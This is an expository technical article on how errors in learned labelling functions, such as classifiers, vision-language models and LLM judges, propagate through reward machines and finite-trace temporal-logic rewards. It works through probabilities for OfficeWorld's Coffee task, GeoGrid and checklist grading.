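# How errors in learned labelling functions propagate through logical and temporal reward structure

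## Labelling functions, reward machines and temporal-logic rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Reward machines and temporal-logic rewards are two closely related ways to specify how that reward is calculated. The designer states the task as a rule over yes-or-no facts, such as "the agent is at the office", and a small automaton checks the rule step by step. The automaton applies the rule exactly, but the facts it receives are often inexact because, outside a simulator, a trained classifier usually has to supply them, and the classifier's mistakes produce wrong rewards.

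In a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of the environment, the reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. In many ordinary tasks, the reward should also depend on what happened earlier. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2017) gives the examples of always closing a door after opening it and providing coffee only after a request. Rewarding these behaviours correctly requires a memory of earlier events, and an automaton is about the simplest form of memory.

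### Propositions, labels and traces

An atomic proposition is a yes-or-no statement about the current step. The designer chooses a set $P$ of propositions, and the label of a step is the subset of $P$ that holds at that step. Two propositions $a$ and $b$ allow four labels, $\{\}$, $\{a\}$, $\{b\}$ and $\{a,b\}$, and $n$ propositions allow $2^n$. The trace of an episode is its sequence of labels.

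The labelling function connects all this to the environment. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*, let the label depend on the current state alone. Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019), in *LTL and Beyond*, use the wider form

$$L : S \times A \times S \to 2^{P},$$

which takes the previous state, the action and the resulting state, and so makes it easier to name events such as a movement.

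The standard test environment is OfficeWorld, a grid of 12 by 9 cells in which the agent moves up, down, left or right. Some cells hold a coffee machine, the mail, an office or a decoration that breaks underfoot, and four others are marked A to D. This gives eight propositions and therefore $2^8 = 256$ possible labels. The Coffee task uses only three of the propositions: $c$ (the agent is at a coffee machine), $o$ (it is at the office) and $d$ (it has stepped on a decoration). The agent must fetch coffee and then reach the office without stepping on a decoration.

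### The reward machine

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define a reward machine as a finite-state automaton that takes labels as input and puts out rewards. In its simple form, the only one needed here, it is a tuple

$$\langle U, u_0, F, \delta_u, \delta_r \rangle .$$

$U$ is a finite set of states, $u_0$ is the initial state, and $F$ is a separate set of terminal states. The transition function $\delta_u : U \times 2^P \to U \cup F$ gives the next state for each state and label, and the reward function $\delta_r : U \times 2^P \to \mathbb{R}$ gives the numerical reward for that transition. In the general form, $\delta_r$ returns a reward function over environment states instead of a number. In diagrams of such machines, each transition has a guard, which is the propositional formula that a label must satisfy for the machine to take that transition.

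For the Coffee task, the machine has a state $u_0$ for "no coffee yet", a state $u_1$ for "carrying coffee", and two terminal states, $u_A$ (accepting) and $u_R$ (rejecting).

| From | Guard | To | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ | $\neg c \wedge \neg d$ | $u_0$ | 0 |
| $u_0$ | $c \wedge \neg o \wedge \neg d$ | $u_1$ | 0 |
| $u_0$ | $c \wedge o \wedge \neg d$ | $u_A$ | 1 |
| $u_0$ | $d$ | $u_R$ | 0 |
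| $u_1$ | $\neg o \wedge \neg d$ | $u_1$ | 0 |
| $u_1$ | $o \wedge \neg d$ | $u_A$ | 1 |
| $u_1$ | $d$ | $u_R$ | 0 |

In either state exactly one guard fits each of the eight labels, which is what makes the machine deterministic.

The third row, for a label containing both $c$ and $o$, follows *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026). Camacho and colleagues omit this row from their machine for the same task, so such a label leads only to $u_1$. The two machines never differ under true labels, because no cell is both a coffee machine and the office. But a classifier can report both propositions at once, and then only the machine with the third row gives a reward.

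Parac and colleagues give a short successful episode, which the machine processes as follows.

| Step | Move | Cell | Label | State after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | (4,6) | $\{\}$ | $u_0$ | 0 |
| 1 | left | (3,6) | $\{c\}$ | $u_1$ | 0 |
| 2 | right | (4,6) | $\{\}$ | $u_1$ | 0 |
| 3 | down | (4,5) | $\{\}$ | $u_1$ | 0 |
| 4 | down | (4,4) | $\{o\}$ | $u_A$ | 1 |

The agent stands in the same cell at steps 0 and 2, but it should move left towards the coffee the first time and down towards the office the second. To choose correctly, it needs to know the machine's state as well as its position. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that the reward is Markovian again over pairs of position and machine state, so ordinary learning algorithms apply. However, the agent learns the machine's state only through labels.

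### Temporal operators over finite traces

Writing a reward machine by hand gets tedious, so a designer may prefer to write a formula. The usual language is linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to "not", "and" and "or". Because episodes end, the relevant variant is LTLf, which is interpreted over finite traces. De Giacomo and Vardi set it out in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. Each formula is true or false at each step $i$ of a trace, and the trace satisfies the formula when the formula is true at step 0.

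| Formula | True at step $i$ when |
|---|---|
| $\neg\varphi$ (not) | $\varphi$ is false at $i$ |
| $\varphi \wedge \psi$ (and) | both are true at $i$ |
| $\varphi \vee \psi$ (or) | at least one is true at $i$ |
| $X\varphi$ (next) | a step $i+1$ exists and $\varphi$ is true there |
| $F\varphi$ (eventually) | $\varphi$ is true at some step from $i$ to the last |
| $G\varphi$ (always) | $\varphi$ is true at every step from $i$ to the last |
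| $\varphi\, U\, \psi$ (until) | $\psi$ is true at some step $j \ge i$, and $\varphi$ at every step from $i$ up to but excluding $j$ |

"Next" and "until" are the basic pair. "Eventually $\varphi$" abbreviates "true until $\varphi$", and "always $\varphi$" abbreviates "not eventually not $\varphi$".

Some temporal formulas behave differently over finite runs than over infinite ones. $X\varphi$ is false at the last step whatever $\varphi$ is, so *DeepDFA* (2026) also lists a weak next, $\neg X \neg\varphi$, which is true there. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that "always eventually $\varphi$" and "eventually always $\varphi$" both reduce to "$\varphi$ holds at the last step". Voloshin and colleagues use the first over infinite runs to require a robot to walk between office and coffee room forever. Over a finite episode, the same formula would make the entire verdict depend on the final label.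 Conditional forms such as $G(\psi \to F\varphi)$, "whenever $\psi$ holds, $\varphi$ holds then or later", keep a sensible meaning.

The Coffee task becomes

$$G\neg d \;\wedge\; F(c \wedge F o).$$

Every LTLf formula has an equivalent deterministic finite automaton, meaning, as *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) puts the standard result, that a trace satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton accepts it. One can build the automaton for the Coffee formula by asking, after each label, what the rest of the trace still has to satisfy:

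- At the start, the whole formula remains.
- After a label with $c$ but neither $o$ nor $d$, what remains is $G\neg d \wedge F o$: no decorations, and the office at some point.
- Once $o$ follows, only $G\neg d$ remains. A trace that stops here satisfies the formula, so this is the accepting state.
- After any label with $d$, nothing can rescue the trace, and what remains is "false".

Those four remainders are the four states of the machine above. The odd third row of its table also follows from the definition of "eventually", which includes the current step, so a single label with both $c$ and $o$ satisfies all of $F(c \wedge F o)$ at once.

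Camacho and colleagues turn such an automaton into a reward machine by giving a reward $r$ on every transition that lands in an accepting state. With the formula as it stands, the agent would receive 1 at the delivery and 1 again at every clean step afterwards, so it could collect more reward by prolonging the episode. They prevent this by adding a third conjunct, under which an agent that has coffee may be in the office only at the final step. Toro Icarte and colleagues, and Parac and colleagues, instead end the episode at the first delivery, as does the running example.

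A designer can also attach separate rewards to several formulas. The combined machine then tracks the state of every formula's automaton, so automata with $m_1, \dots, m_n$ states can produce a machine with up to $m_1 \times \dots \times m_n$ states. If a misread proposition appears in several formulas, it can move several of the automata in the same step. Even a single automaton can, in the worst case, be doubly exponential in the length of its formula, though Camacho and colleagues note that practical tools exist.

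They also prove that the compiled machine and the original formulas assign the same reward to every history. This result is relative to a given $L$, because the formulas are evaluated on the sequence of labels that $L$ produces. Compilation therefore neither adds nor removes errors, so if the formulas are correct, any wrong reward results from a wrong label.

### Why the labels come from a classifier, and how often it errs

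In OfficeWorld the labelling function is a lookup table from coordinates to propositions, and it is perfect because the programmer has access to the simulator's state. Without that access, someone has to build a detector. Camacho and colleagues mention states that are arrays of pixels, from which no designer can directly write a test for "the agent has wood". *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adds partial observability, with the example of an autonomous car at an intersection. The rule for how the car should behave is easy to write in temporal logic, but the car has to infer the colour of the light, the presence of a pedestrian on the crossing and the intentions of other drivers from cameras and LiDAR, whose view may be blocked. The detector may be a task-specific classifier, a physical sensor or a large pretrained model. It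 works from the agent's observations rather than the true state, and it can be wrong.

Two numbers describe a yes-or-no detector. The true-positive rate is the probability that it reports a proposition that holds, and the false-positive rate is the probability that it reports one that does not. Parac and colleagues use the equivalent pair from medical testing, sensitivity (the true-positive rate) and specificity (one minus the false-positive rate).

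The calculations in later sections assume an episode of 100 steps, with a true-positive rate of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.01 for every proposition. Errors are independent across steps and across propositions unless stated otherwise. These are round figures for illustration rather than measurements of any system, but they are not extreme. Parac and colleagues use 0.99 for both sensitivity and specificity in a worked example.

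False detections can far outnumber misses. If, in 100 steps, the agent is at the coffee machine once, at the office once and never on a decoration, the detector has two chances to miss an event and will miss 0.1 on average. It has $99 + 99 + 100 = 298$ chances to report an event that did not occur, and will do so about three times.

The most doubtful assumption on the list is that errors are independent. Li and colleagues show that a model queried repeatedly tends to repeat its errors, and several of the results for independent errors change when it does.

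### Where a wrong label enters

A second episode differs from the successful one above only in that the classifier outputs the office label at step 2, when the agent is holding coffee and is back in cell (4,6). The effect depends on which part of the system uses the classifier's output.

A labelling error may affect only the agent's own record of its task state. In the set-up of Li and colleagues, the true labels determine the reward during training, but the agent never sees them and has to estimate the machine's state. The simplest method is deterministic tracking, which they call "Naive". It feeds the classifier's labels to the automaton as if they were correct, so the estimated state is $\hat u_t = \delta_u(\hat u_{t-1}, \hat\sigma_t)$, where $\hat\sigma_t$ is the reported label. Each estimate builds on the one before, so an error carries forward. In the Coffee episode, the agent's record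 jumps to $u_A$ while the true machine is still in $u_1$, and no reward arrives. Li and colleagues give the example of a mining robot that must bring gold to a depot. The robot assigns one cell of worthless iron pyrite a 0.6 chance of being gold, and with a cut-off of one half, the tracker records gold after a dig there. The robot's record is then wrong, but the reward still depends on the true labels, so training can counteract the mistake.

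That correction disappears when the classifier's labels also drive the machine that gives the reward. The false "office" label now produces a reward of 1 for coffee that nobody received. This is a false acceptance, in which the rule marks an episode as successful when it has failed or, as here, has not yet succeeded. The opposite error is a missed acceptance, in which the agent reaches the office but the classifier overlooks it. Parac and colleagues work with rewards of this kind, but compute them from a probability distribution over machine states, so a doubtful label typically shifts the reward by only a fraction of a unit.

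The last place a label error can enter is the decision that the episode has ended. Both terminal states of the Coffee machine stop the episode, so if the classifier controls termination, the false "office" halts the agent two moves short of the real one. A false "decoration" at step 2 would also halt it, with no reward. No later label can correct either mistake, because the episode is over. A missed decoration lets an episode that should have failed continue and perhaps collect its reward. Parac and colleagues exclude these errors by assuming that termination is known with certainty, which they think reasonable where a supervisor, such as a human, can judge accurately whether the task is complete. This is a substantial assumption, since a supervisor who can always tell success from failure already knows the result that the reward machine was meant to compute. Without such a supervisor, and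 without true rewards in training, the one false "office" corrupts the record, triggers the reward and ends the episode in the same step.

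## Label errors within one time step: base rates, conjunction, disjunction and negation

A detector with a 1% error rate can still be wrong in a third of its positive reports if the event it detects is rare. Parac and colleagues work through this for the coffee detector in OfficeWorld, giving it a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.99. Two of the 108 cells hold a coffee machine, so before any reading the probability that the agent is at one is 2/108, or about 0.019. After a positive report, Bayes' rule gives

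$$P(c \mid \text{report}) = \frac{0.99 \cdot \frac{2}{108}}{0.99 \cdot \frac{2}{108} + 0.01 \cdot \frac{106}{108}} \approx 0.65 .$$

Counting steps gives the same figure. Over 10,800 steps spread evenly across the grid, the agent spends 200 at a coffee machine, and the detector reports 198 of them. It also produces 106 false reports over the other 10,600 steps, so 198 of its 304 reports are true. The absence of a report is far more informative, since the probability of coffee is then only 0.0002. The office occupies a single cell, so a report of "office" from an equally accurate detector has only a 0.48 probability of being true.

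Written as odds, the rule shows which error rate matters most:

$$\frac{P(c \mid \text{report})}{P(\neg c \mid \text{report})} = \frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}} \times \frac{P(c)}{P(\neg c)} ,$$

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. A perfect true-positive rate would raise the 0.651 for coffee only to 0.654. A false-positive rate of 0.001 would raise it to 0.95.

The prior of 2/108 assumes that the agent spreads its time evenly over the map, which a trained agent does not do. In the previous section's five-step episode, the agent spends one step at the coffee machine, and with a prior of 1/5 the same report is true with probability 0.96. The reliability of a report therefore changes with the policy, even if the detector stays the same, and a prior estimated from the map goes out of date during training.

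A reward machine needs a definite label, so a simple system applies a cut-off to these probabilities. With a cut-off of 0.5, every coffee report above would pass and every office report would fail, so the machine could never reach its accepting state. Parac and colleagues saw this kind of failure in an experiment on the Coffee task, with detectors whose positive reports were true 80% of the time. The agent did well with a cut-off of 0.7, which accepted the reports, but a cut-off of 0.9 rejected them all and made it impossible to learn a reward machine. With two coffee cells on the map, their "80% confidence" describes a good sensor, with a sensitivity and specificity of about 0.995.

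### Accuracy, precision and a measured labeller

Accuracy, the share of steps on which a detector is right, is a poor measure of a detector's quality when the event is rare. In the 100-step example with rates of 0.95 and 0.01, where the agent is at the coffee machine once, the coffee detector's expected accuracy is 98.96%. A detector that never reports coffee has an accuracy of 99%, but a reward machine that relied on it would never leave $u_0$. Despite its high accuracy, the working detector has a precision of only about 49%, where precision is the share of positive reports that are true.

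In *RM-VLM*, Parac and Ardon (2026) measured these quantities for Gemma-4-31B, a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. They compared its answers with the true labels in three simulated environments. In GeoGrid, an agent walks over coloured circles and triangles on an 8 by 8 grid. OGBench-Scene has a robot arm with a drawer, a window and a cube. In MiniWorld-Pickup, an agent collects balls and boxes in a 3D room. The table gives some of their results as percentages. The false-positive rates in the last column follow from the other figures.

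| Environment | Proposition | Frames where true | Accuracy | Precision | Recall (TPR) | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid | on a circle | 4.3 | 99.4 | 88.5 | 98.7 | 0.6 |
| GeoGrid | on a triangle | 11.4 | 99.5 | 96.7 | 98.8 | 0.4 |
| OGBench-Scene | drawer unlocked | 51.8 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 98.0 | 1.4 |
| OGBench-Scene | cube in drawer | 17.0 | 99.3 | 97.8 | 98.4 | 0.5 |
| OGBench-Scene | drawer open | 31.9 | 74.6 | 56.3 | 90.1 | 33 |
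| OGBench-Scene | window open | 36.1 | 59.0 | 42.8 | 40.3 | 30 |
| MiniWorld-Pickup | red object picked up | 0.9 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 98.3 | under 0.01 |

The "circle" and "triangle" labels are almost equally accurate, but a "circle" report is more than three times as likely to be false as a "triangle" report. Most of the difference comes from the base rate. If circles were ten times rarer and the detector's error rates stayed the same, its precision would fall from 88.5% to about 43%, while its accuracy would stay at 99.4%. Pickup events are even rarer, and precision for them is high only because the false-positive rate is tiny.

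The model's errors on "window open" reflect a real failure of perception. It is right on 59.0% of frames, while always answering "no" would be right on 63.9%. A positive report provides little information, raising the probability that the window is open from 36% to 43%. The difficulty is specific to this proposition, because the same model almost always identifies whether the drawer is locked in the same scenes.

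Parac and Ardon also trained a small image classifier on the model's labels, since querying the large model at every step would be impractical. On GeoGrid the classifier outperformed the large model, and precision for "circle" rose from 88.5% to 100.0%. For "window open", precision and recall stayed at 41.4% and 37.6%. A plausible explanation is that the classifier learns the large model's consistent mistakes but not its scattered ones.

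Far simpler detectors also perform much better on some propositions than on others. Parac and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 1,000 random OfficeWorld episodes and scored them by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The average F1 over ten runs was 0.94 for coffee, 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for decorations. The decoration proposition, which scored worst, appears in every guard of the Coffee reward machine.

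### Conjunction, disjunction and negation

A guard fires when the reported label satisfies it. If errors are independent, the probability of a whole reported label is the product of the probabilities of its separate reports. Parac and Ardon also use this error model.

For a conjunction of $n$ propositions, of which $k$ truly hold,

$$P(\text{guard fires}) = \text{TPR}^{\,k} \cdot \text{FPR}^{\,n-k} .$$

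If each label has a true-positive rate of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.01, and errors are independent, a guard of five true conjuncts fires with probability $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$, so it misses almost a quarter of the cases in which it should fire. If one conjunct is false, the guard fires wrongly with probability $0.01 \times 0.95^4 \approx 0.008$. If two are false, the probability is below 0.0001.

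A disjunction mirrors a conjunction, because "$a$ or $b$" is the negation of "not $a$ and not $b$". It is labelled true unless every proposition in it is labelled false. When all $n$ propositions are false, it is wrongly labelled true with probability $1 - 0.99^n$, and when exactly one is true, it is wrongly labelled false with probability $0.05 \times 0.99^{n-1}$.

| Propositions | "And", all true: fires | "And", one false: fires | "Or", all false: fires | "Or", one true: silent |
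|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.0100 | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.903 | 0.0095 | 0.020 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0.774 | 0.0081 | 0.049 | 0.048 |
| 10 | 0.599 | 0.0063 | 0.096 | 0.046 |

Longer conjunctions lose true cases and longer disjunctions collect false ones, while the opposite error hardly changes in either.

Negation swaps false positives and misses. The condition "not on a decoration" counts as satisfied whenever the decoration detector does not fire, which has probability 0.99 when there is no decoration and 0.05 when the agent has just stepped on one. The false-positive rate of a negated condition is therefore the miss rate of its detector, so tuning detectors to avoid false alarms makes every negated condition in the guards less safe.

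At the OGBench-Scene rates, guards that combine the drawer and window labels barely distinguish an open window from a shut one. If the label errors are independent, a guard for "drawer and window both open" would fire on 36% of frames where both are open and on 27% of frames where only the drawer is. A guard for "both shut" would fire on 47% of frames where both are shut and on 40% of frames where only the window is open.

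### The Coffee guard

In the Coffee reward machine, the transition from $u_0$ to $u_1$ has the guard $c \wedge \neg o \wedge \neg d$. It fires with probability $0.95 \times 0.99 \times 0.99 \approx 0.931$ at the coffee machine and $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 0.99 \approx 0.0098$ in an empty cell. The ratio is 95, the same as for the coffee detector alone. The negated conjuncts separate this transition from the others, as intended, but they add some misses and make the guard no better at distinguishing a coffee machine from an empty cell.

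When the guard does not fire, one of the others from $u_0$ does. The full set of probabilities for a single step is:

| True label | Stays in $u_0$ | Moves to $u_1$ | Moves to $u_A$ | Moves to $u_R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\{\}$ | 0.9801 | 0.0098 | 0.0001 | 0.0100 |
| $\{c\}$ | 0.0495 | 0.9311 | 0.0094 | 0.0100 |
| $\{o\}$ | 0.9801 | 0.0005 | 0.0094 | 0.0100 |
| $\{d\}$ | 0.0495 | 0.0005 | 0.000005 | 0.9500 |

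The correct destinations are $u_0$ for $\{\}$ and $\{o\}$, $u_1$ for $\{c\}$ and $u_R$ for $\{d\}$. The two most likely errors each have probability 0.0495. In one, the machine misses the coffee, and in the other, it misses the decoration and a failed episode continues.

False acceptance from $u_0$ is about 95 times as likely at the office or at the coffee machine as in an empty cell. An empty cell requires two false reports in the same step, but at either landmark one of the two propositions is true, so only the other must be falsely reported. Once the machine is in $u_1$, a single false "office" is enough, and the probability of false acceptance in an empty cell rises from 0.0001 to 0.0099. These probabilities are per step, and the risk recurs at every step of an episode.

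### Errors that occur together on different propositions

All these products assume independent errors. Parac and colleagues adopt an assumption of this kind and note that it is common in models of noisy labels. It fails easily, because glare on a camera lens can disturb every detector that reads the image, and two detectors that share a neural network are both prone to error on inputs the network handles poorly.

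Without independence, the individual rates still set limits. If two conjuncts come out as satisfied with probabilities $a$ and $b$, then

$$\max(0,\, a+b-1) \;\le\; P(\text{both}) \;\le\; \min(a, b) .$$

The upper limit holds because the two events cannot happen together more often than either one happens. The lower limit holds because the failures have probabilities $1-a$ and $1-b$, so the probability of at least one failure is at most their sum, $2-a-b$, which it reaches when the failures never overlap. For $n$ conjuncts, the lower limit is the sum of the probabilities minus $n-1$, or zero if that is negative.

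| Guard | Lowest | Independent errors | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 conjuncts, all true | 0.75 | 0.774 | 0.95 |
| 10 conjuncts, all true | 0.50 | 0.599 | 0.95 |
| 5 conjuncts, one false | 0 | 0.0081 | 0.01 |
| 2 conjuncts, both false | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

For missed detections, independent errors are close to the worst case. Misses that fall on the same time step do less harm than misses spread over many steps, because a conjunction fails only once per step however many of its parts fail. For false firing, correlated errors are worse than independent ones. If each detector has a 1% false-positive rate, a guard with two false conjuncts is a hundred times less likely to fire falsely than a guard with one when the errors are independent, but just as likely when the detectors always err together.

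In the Coffee machine, correlation between detector errors affects the probability of jumping from $u_0$ to $u_A$ in an empty cell. If the coffee and office detectors misfire only together, that probability rises from 0.0001 to about 0.01. The false moves to $u_1$ disappear, because they require "not office" and every false coffee report now comes with a false office report. A classifier that must choose exactly one category per image can never report coffee and office together, so it can never trigger the jump to $u_A$.

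Dependence between the true propositions, as distinct from dependence between detector errors, can help identify false reports. In GeoGrid every object has a colour and a shape, so "red" never holds alone. Parac and Ardon give an example with a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, in which two of the 64 cells hold a red object. Based on the red detector alone, a report of "red" has a 0.37 probability of being true. That probability drops to about 0.06 if no shape detector reports anything, and rises to 0.84 if the circle detector also fires. The shape detectors therefore provide a check on the colour detectors, but the calculation assumes that their errors are independent. If a model falsely detects a whole red circle, it produces both reports at once and the check misses the error.

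### Checklists graded by language models

The same arithmetic applies when a language model grades work against a checklist and the work passes only if every answer is "yes". The checklist is a conjunction, and the grading model, usually called the judge, is the labelling function.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, measured judges' errors on single criteria, using 2,458 human-labelled pairs of outputs and criteria. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the true-positive rate and one minus the false-positive rate, which a judge cannot inflate by always giving the more common answer. The best of 18 models reached 94.7% on research reports and 89.4% on the work records of coding agents. Human reference scores were similar, at 94.5% and 90.5%, and two independent sets of human labels agreed on only 90.4% of the criteria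 before adjudication. If a judge's errors are independent and its false-positive and false-negative rates are equal, an output that meets ten criteria passes all ten with probability $0.947^{10} \approx 0.58$ for research reports and $0.894^{10} \approx 0.33$ for coding.

Whole checklists behave roughly like this. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared a single overall verdict with checklists of 3, 6 and 10 general checks on two sets of human-labelled texts. RAGTruth holds answers and summaries that may contain invented claims, and SummEdits holds summaries that may contradict their source. The figures are percentages.

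| Grading | RAGTruth: good passed | RAGTruth: bad caught | SummEdits: good passed | SummEdits: bad caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 80.6 | 88.1 | 91.1 | 76.0 |
| 3 checks | 77.5 | 92.5 | 86.3 | 77.4 |
| 6 checks | 55.6 | 96.2 | 79.5 | 80.8 |
| 10 checks | 41.2 | 95.0 | 76.7 | 83.6 |

On RAGTruth, increasing the number of checks from 3 to 10 lowered the share of good responses that passed by 36 points and raised the share of bad responses caught by at most 4 points. Many of these false failures come from checks that are too strict rather than from a judge that misreads the text. One check that prohibited any inference beyond the source failed 21 or 22 of the 40 good answers to questions, although the human annotators had accepted such inferences. A wrong "no" makes the conjunction fail whether it comes from the judge or from the wording of the check.

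The evidence on independence is mixed. In a third task, which graded security reports on synthetic cloud systems, Asgari and colleagues found that the product of the individual pass rates predicted the pass rate of correct reports to within 2 points across 12 versions of the checklist. This is weaker evidence for independence than it appears, because a check that fails every correct report for a given system makes both the predicted and actual pass rates zero. The question-answering half of RAGTruth provides evidence against independence. The three strictest checks there passed roughly 46%, 60% and 69% of good answers, so under independence about 19% would pass all three. In fact 33.8% passed all ten checks, so the false failures must have clustered on the same answers. The bound $\min(a,b)$ limits the joint pass rate to about 46%.

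A checklist that rejects nearly every report can still have high accuracy if most of the reports are flawed. One checklist for the security task passed 5.6% of correct reports and caught 98.6% of flawed ones. Its accuracy is 89% on a test set in which 90% of the reports are flawed, but only 52% on a balanced set.

Allowing one failed check in a conjunction lets much more correct work pass, but also much more work that fails a requirement. When Asgari and colleagues allowed one "no" on that checklist, the share of correct reports that passed rose from 5.6% to 69.4%. With ten checks and the rates used above, the same change raises the pass rate of fully correct work from 60% to 91%, but work that fails one requirement passes 63% of the time instead of 0.6%. The change is therefore unsuitable for a guard whose conjuncts are all essential. If the Coffee guard allowed one failed conjunct, it would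 fire in almost every empty cell, because "not office" and "not decoration" hold there and only the coffee is missing.

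## How "eventually" and "always" respond to false positives and false negatives

A single label can decide whether a whole episode satisfies "eventually $p$" or "always $p$". "Eventually $p$" becomes true at the first step where the detector labels $p$ true, and "always $p$" becomes false at the first step where it labels $p$ false. Later labels cannot reverse either result, so one false positive can wrongly satisfy "eventually $p$" and one false negative can wrongly violate "always $p$". Longer episodes give these errors more chances to occur.

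### One wrong label

Suppose the rule is "eventually $p$", written $Fp$, and $p$ never holds during an episode of $T$ steps. The verdict is right only if the detector stays silent at every step. If errors are independent, that has probability $(1-\text{FPR})^T$, so

$$P(\text{false satisfaction of } Fp) = 1-(1-\text{FPR})^T .$$

If a detector has a false-positive rate of 0.01 per step and its errors are independent, the probability of at least one false positive in 100 steps is 0.63. Because one false positive is enough to satisfy "eventually", the detector marks almost two thirds of failed 100-step episodes as successes.

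Misses do much less harm than false positives. An event that lasts $m$ steps goes unreported only if the detector misses it at every step, which has probability $(1-\text{TPR})^m$. At a true-positive rate of 0.95, this probability is 0.05 for a one-step event and 0.0025 for a two-step event, regardless of episode length.

For "always $p$", the roles of false positives and false negatives reverse, because $Gp$ means "not eventually not $p$". If $p$ holds throughout, the detector must report it at all $T$ steps, so the probability of a false violation is $1-\text{TPR}^T$, or 0.994 at 100 steps. A real lapse of $m$ steps is missed only if the detector wrongly reports $p$ at every one of them, which has probability $\text{FPR}^m$.

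Safety rules usually take the form "never $h$", where $h$ is a hazard, and the damaging error is again the false positive. The probability of at least one false alarm in a safe episode is $1-(1-\text{FPR})^T$, and a one-step hazard goes undetected with probability $1-\text{TPR}$. These formulas match those for "eventually $h$" because "never $h$" is its negation, but a false positive now marks a safe episode as a violation, and a missed hazard means a dangerous episode is treated as safe.

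| Rule and what truly happens | Damaging error | Probability | $T=10$ | $T=100$ | $T=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Fp$, $p$ never holds | false positive | $1-(1-\text{FPR})^T$ | 0.096 | 0.634 | 0.99996 |
| $Fp$, $p$ holds for one step | false negative | $1-\text{TPR}$ | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| $Gp$, $p$ holds throughout | false negative | $1-\text{TPR}^T$ | 0.401 | 0.994 | over 0.99999 |
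| $Gp$, $p$ fails for one step | false positive | $\text{FPR}$ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| $G\neg h$, no hazard | false positive | $1-(1-\text{FPR})^T$ | 0.096 | 0.634 | 0.99996 |
| $G\neg h$, one-step hazard | false negative | $1-\text{TPR}$ | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A designer can sometimes choose between a detector for "road clear" and one for "obstacle". The rules "always clear" and "never an obstacle" mean the same thing, but they produce different error rates. If both detectors have a true-positive rate of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.01, the first rule wrongly marks 99% of safe 100-step episodes as violations, while the second wrongly marks 63%.

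The constant rows give the probability that the event goes unreported. The verdict on the episode is wrong less often, because a false positive at another step can make up for the miss. With a one-step event in 100 steps, $Fp$ comes out false with probability only $0.05 \times 0.99^{99} \approx 0.018$. It therefore comes out true in 98% of the episodes that contain the event, but also in 63% of those that do not. If half of all episodes succeed, a reported success is genuine 61% of the time. The figure is 91% for episodes of 10 steps and 50% for episodes of 1,000, where the verdict carries practically no information.

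Keeping the probability of false satisfaction below a small $\delta$ over $T$ steps requires a false-positive rate of about $\delta/T$. For a 1% risk over 100 steps, that rate is about 1 in 10,000, a hundredth of the detector's rate assumed here.

### A test with injected errors

Parac and Ardon tested how label noise affects whole episodes in GeoGrid by flipping each true label at random with a fixed probability. One task was to visit a red, a blue and a green object in that order while always avoiding triangles. Their prompt for generating reward machines encodes such a constraint as transitions to the rejecting state, so one false positive for "triangle" can end the task.

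With flip rates of 0.5%, 2% and 5%, deterministic tracking had the wrong machine state at some point in 11%, 37% and 64% of episodes. The formula $1-(1-\epsilon)^n$, where $\epsilon$ is the flip rate and $n = 23$ is the number of chances for a damaging flip, gives 11%, 37% and 69%. In a second task, visiting all six objects in colour order, the reported figures were 15%, 46% and 75%, close to the formula's values for $n = 30$. The fit supports the claim that errors compound over an episode, but not the contrast between "eventually" and "always", because both tasks also have ordered stages, where a false report can advance the machine too early.

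### Worst cases and probabilities

The same problem arises in runtime verification, which analyses a system's executions as they happen instead of exploring a complete model in advance (Bollig, *Runtime Verification*, 2026). The monitor, the program that checks the rule, may also receive faulty observations. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) defines four basic faults: a label may be corrupted into another, lost, repeated, or swapped with its neighbour. The paper uses these to examine which properties are immune to which faults.

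The definitions of $Fp$ and $Gp$ imply that neither changes when labels swap places or repeat. Losing a label can make $Fp$ false if $p$ held at only one step, but it cannot make a true $Gp$ false. A classifier error amounts to corrupting a label, which can make either formula wrongly true or wrongly false. Unlimited corruptions can turn any finite trace into any other of the same length, so only error rates, not a worst-case analysis, can then distinguish a good detector from a useless one.

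### "Until" and deadlines

"Not $a$ until $b$" is a race between two detectors. Hatanaka, Yamashina and Matsubara (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning of Action and Query Policies with LTL Instructions*, track such a formula by rewriting it after each label. It becomes true if the detector reports $b$, false if it reports $a$, and otherwise stays as it is. If neither event ever occurs and both detectors have the same false-positive rate $f$, the probability of false satisfaction is

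$$\frac{1-(1-f)^{2T}}{2-f},$$

counting a simultaneous report of both as satisfaction, as the definition of "until" requires. For $f = 0.01$ and 100 steps, this is 0.44. That is lower than the 0.63 for "eventually $b$" alone, because a false $a$ often comes first and makes the formula false.

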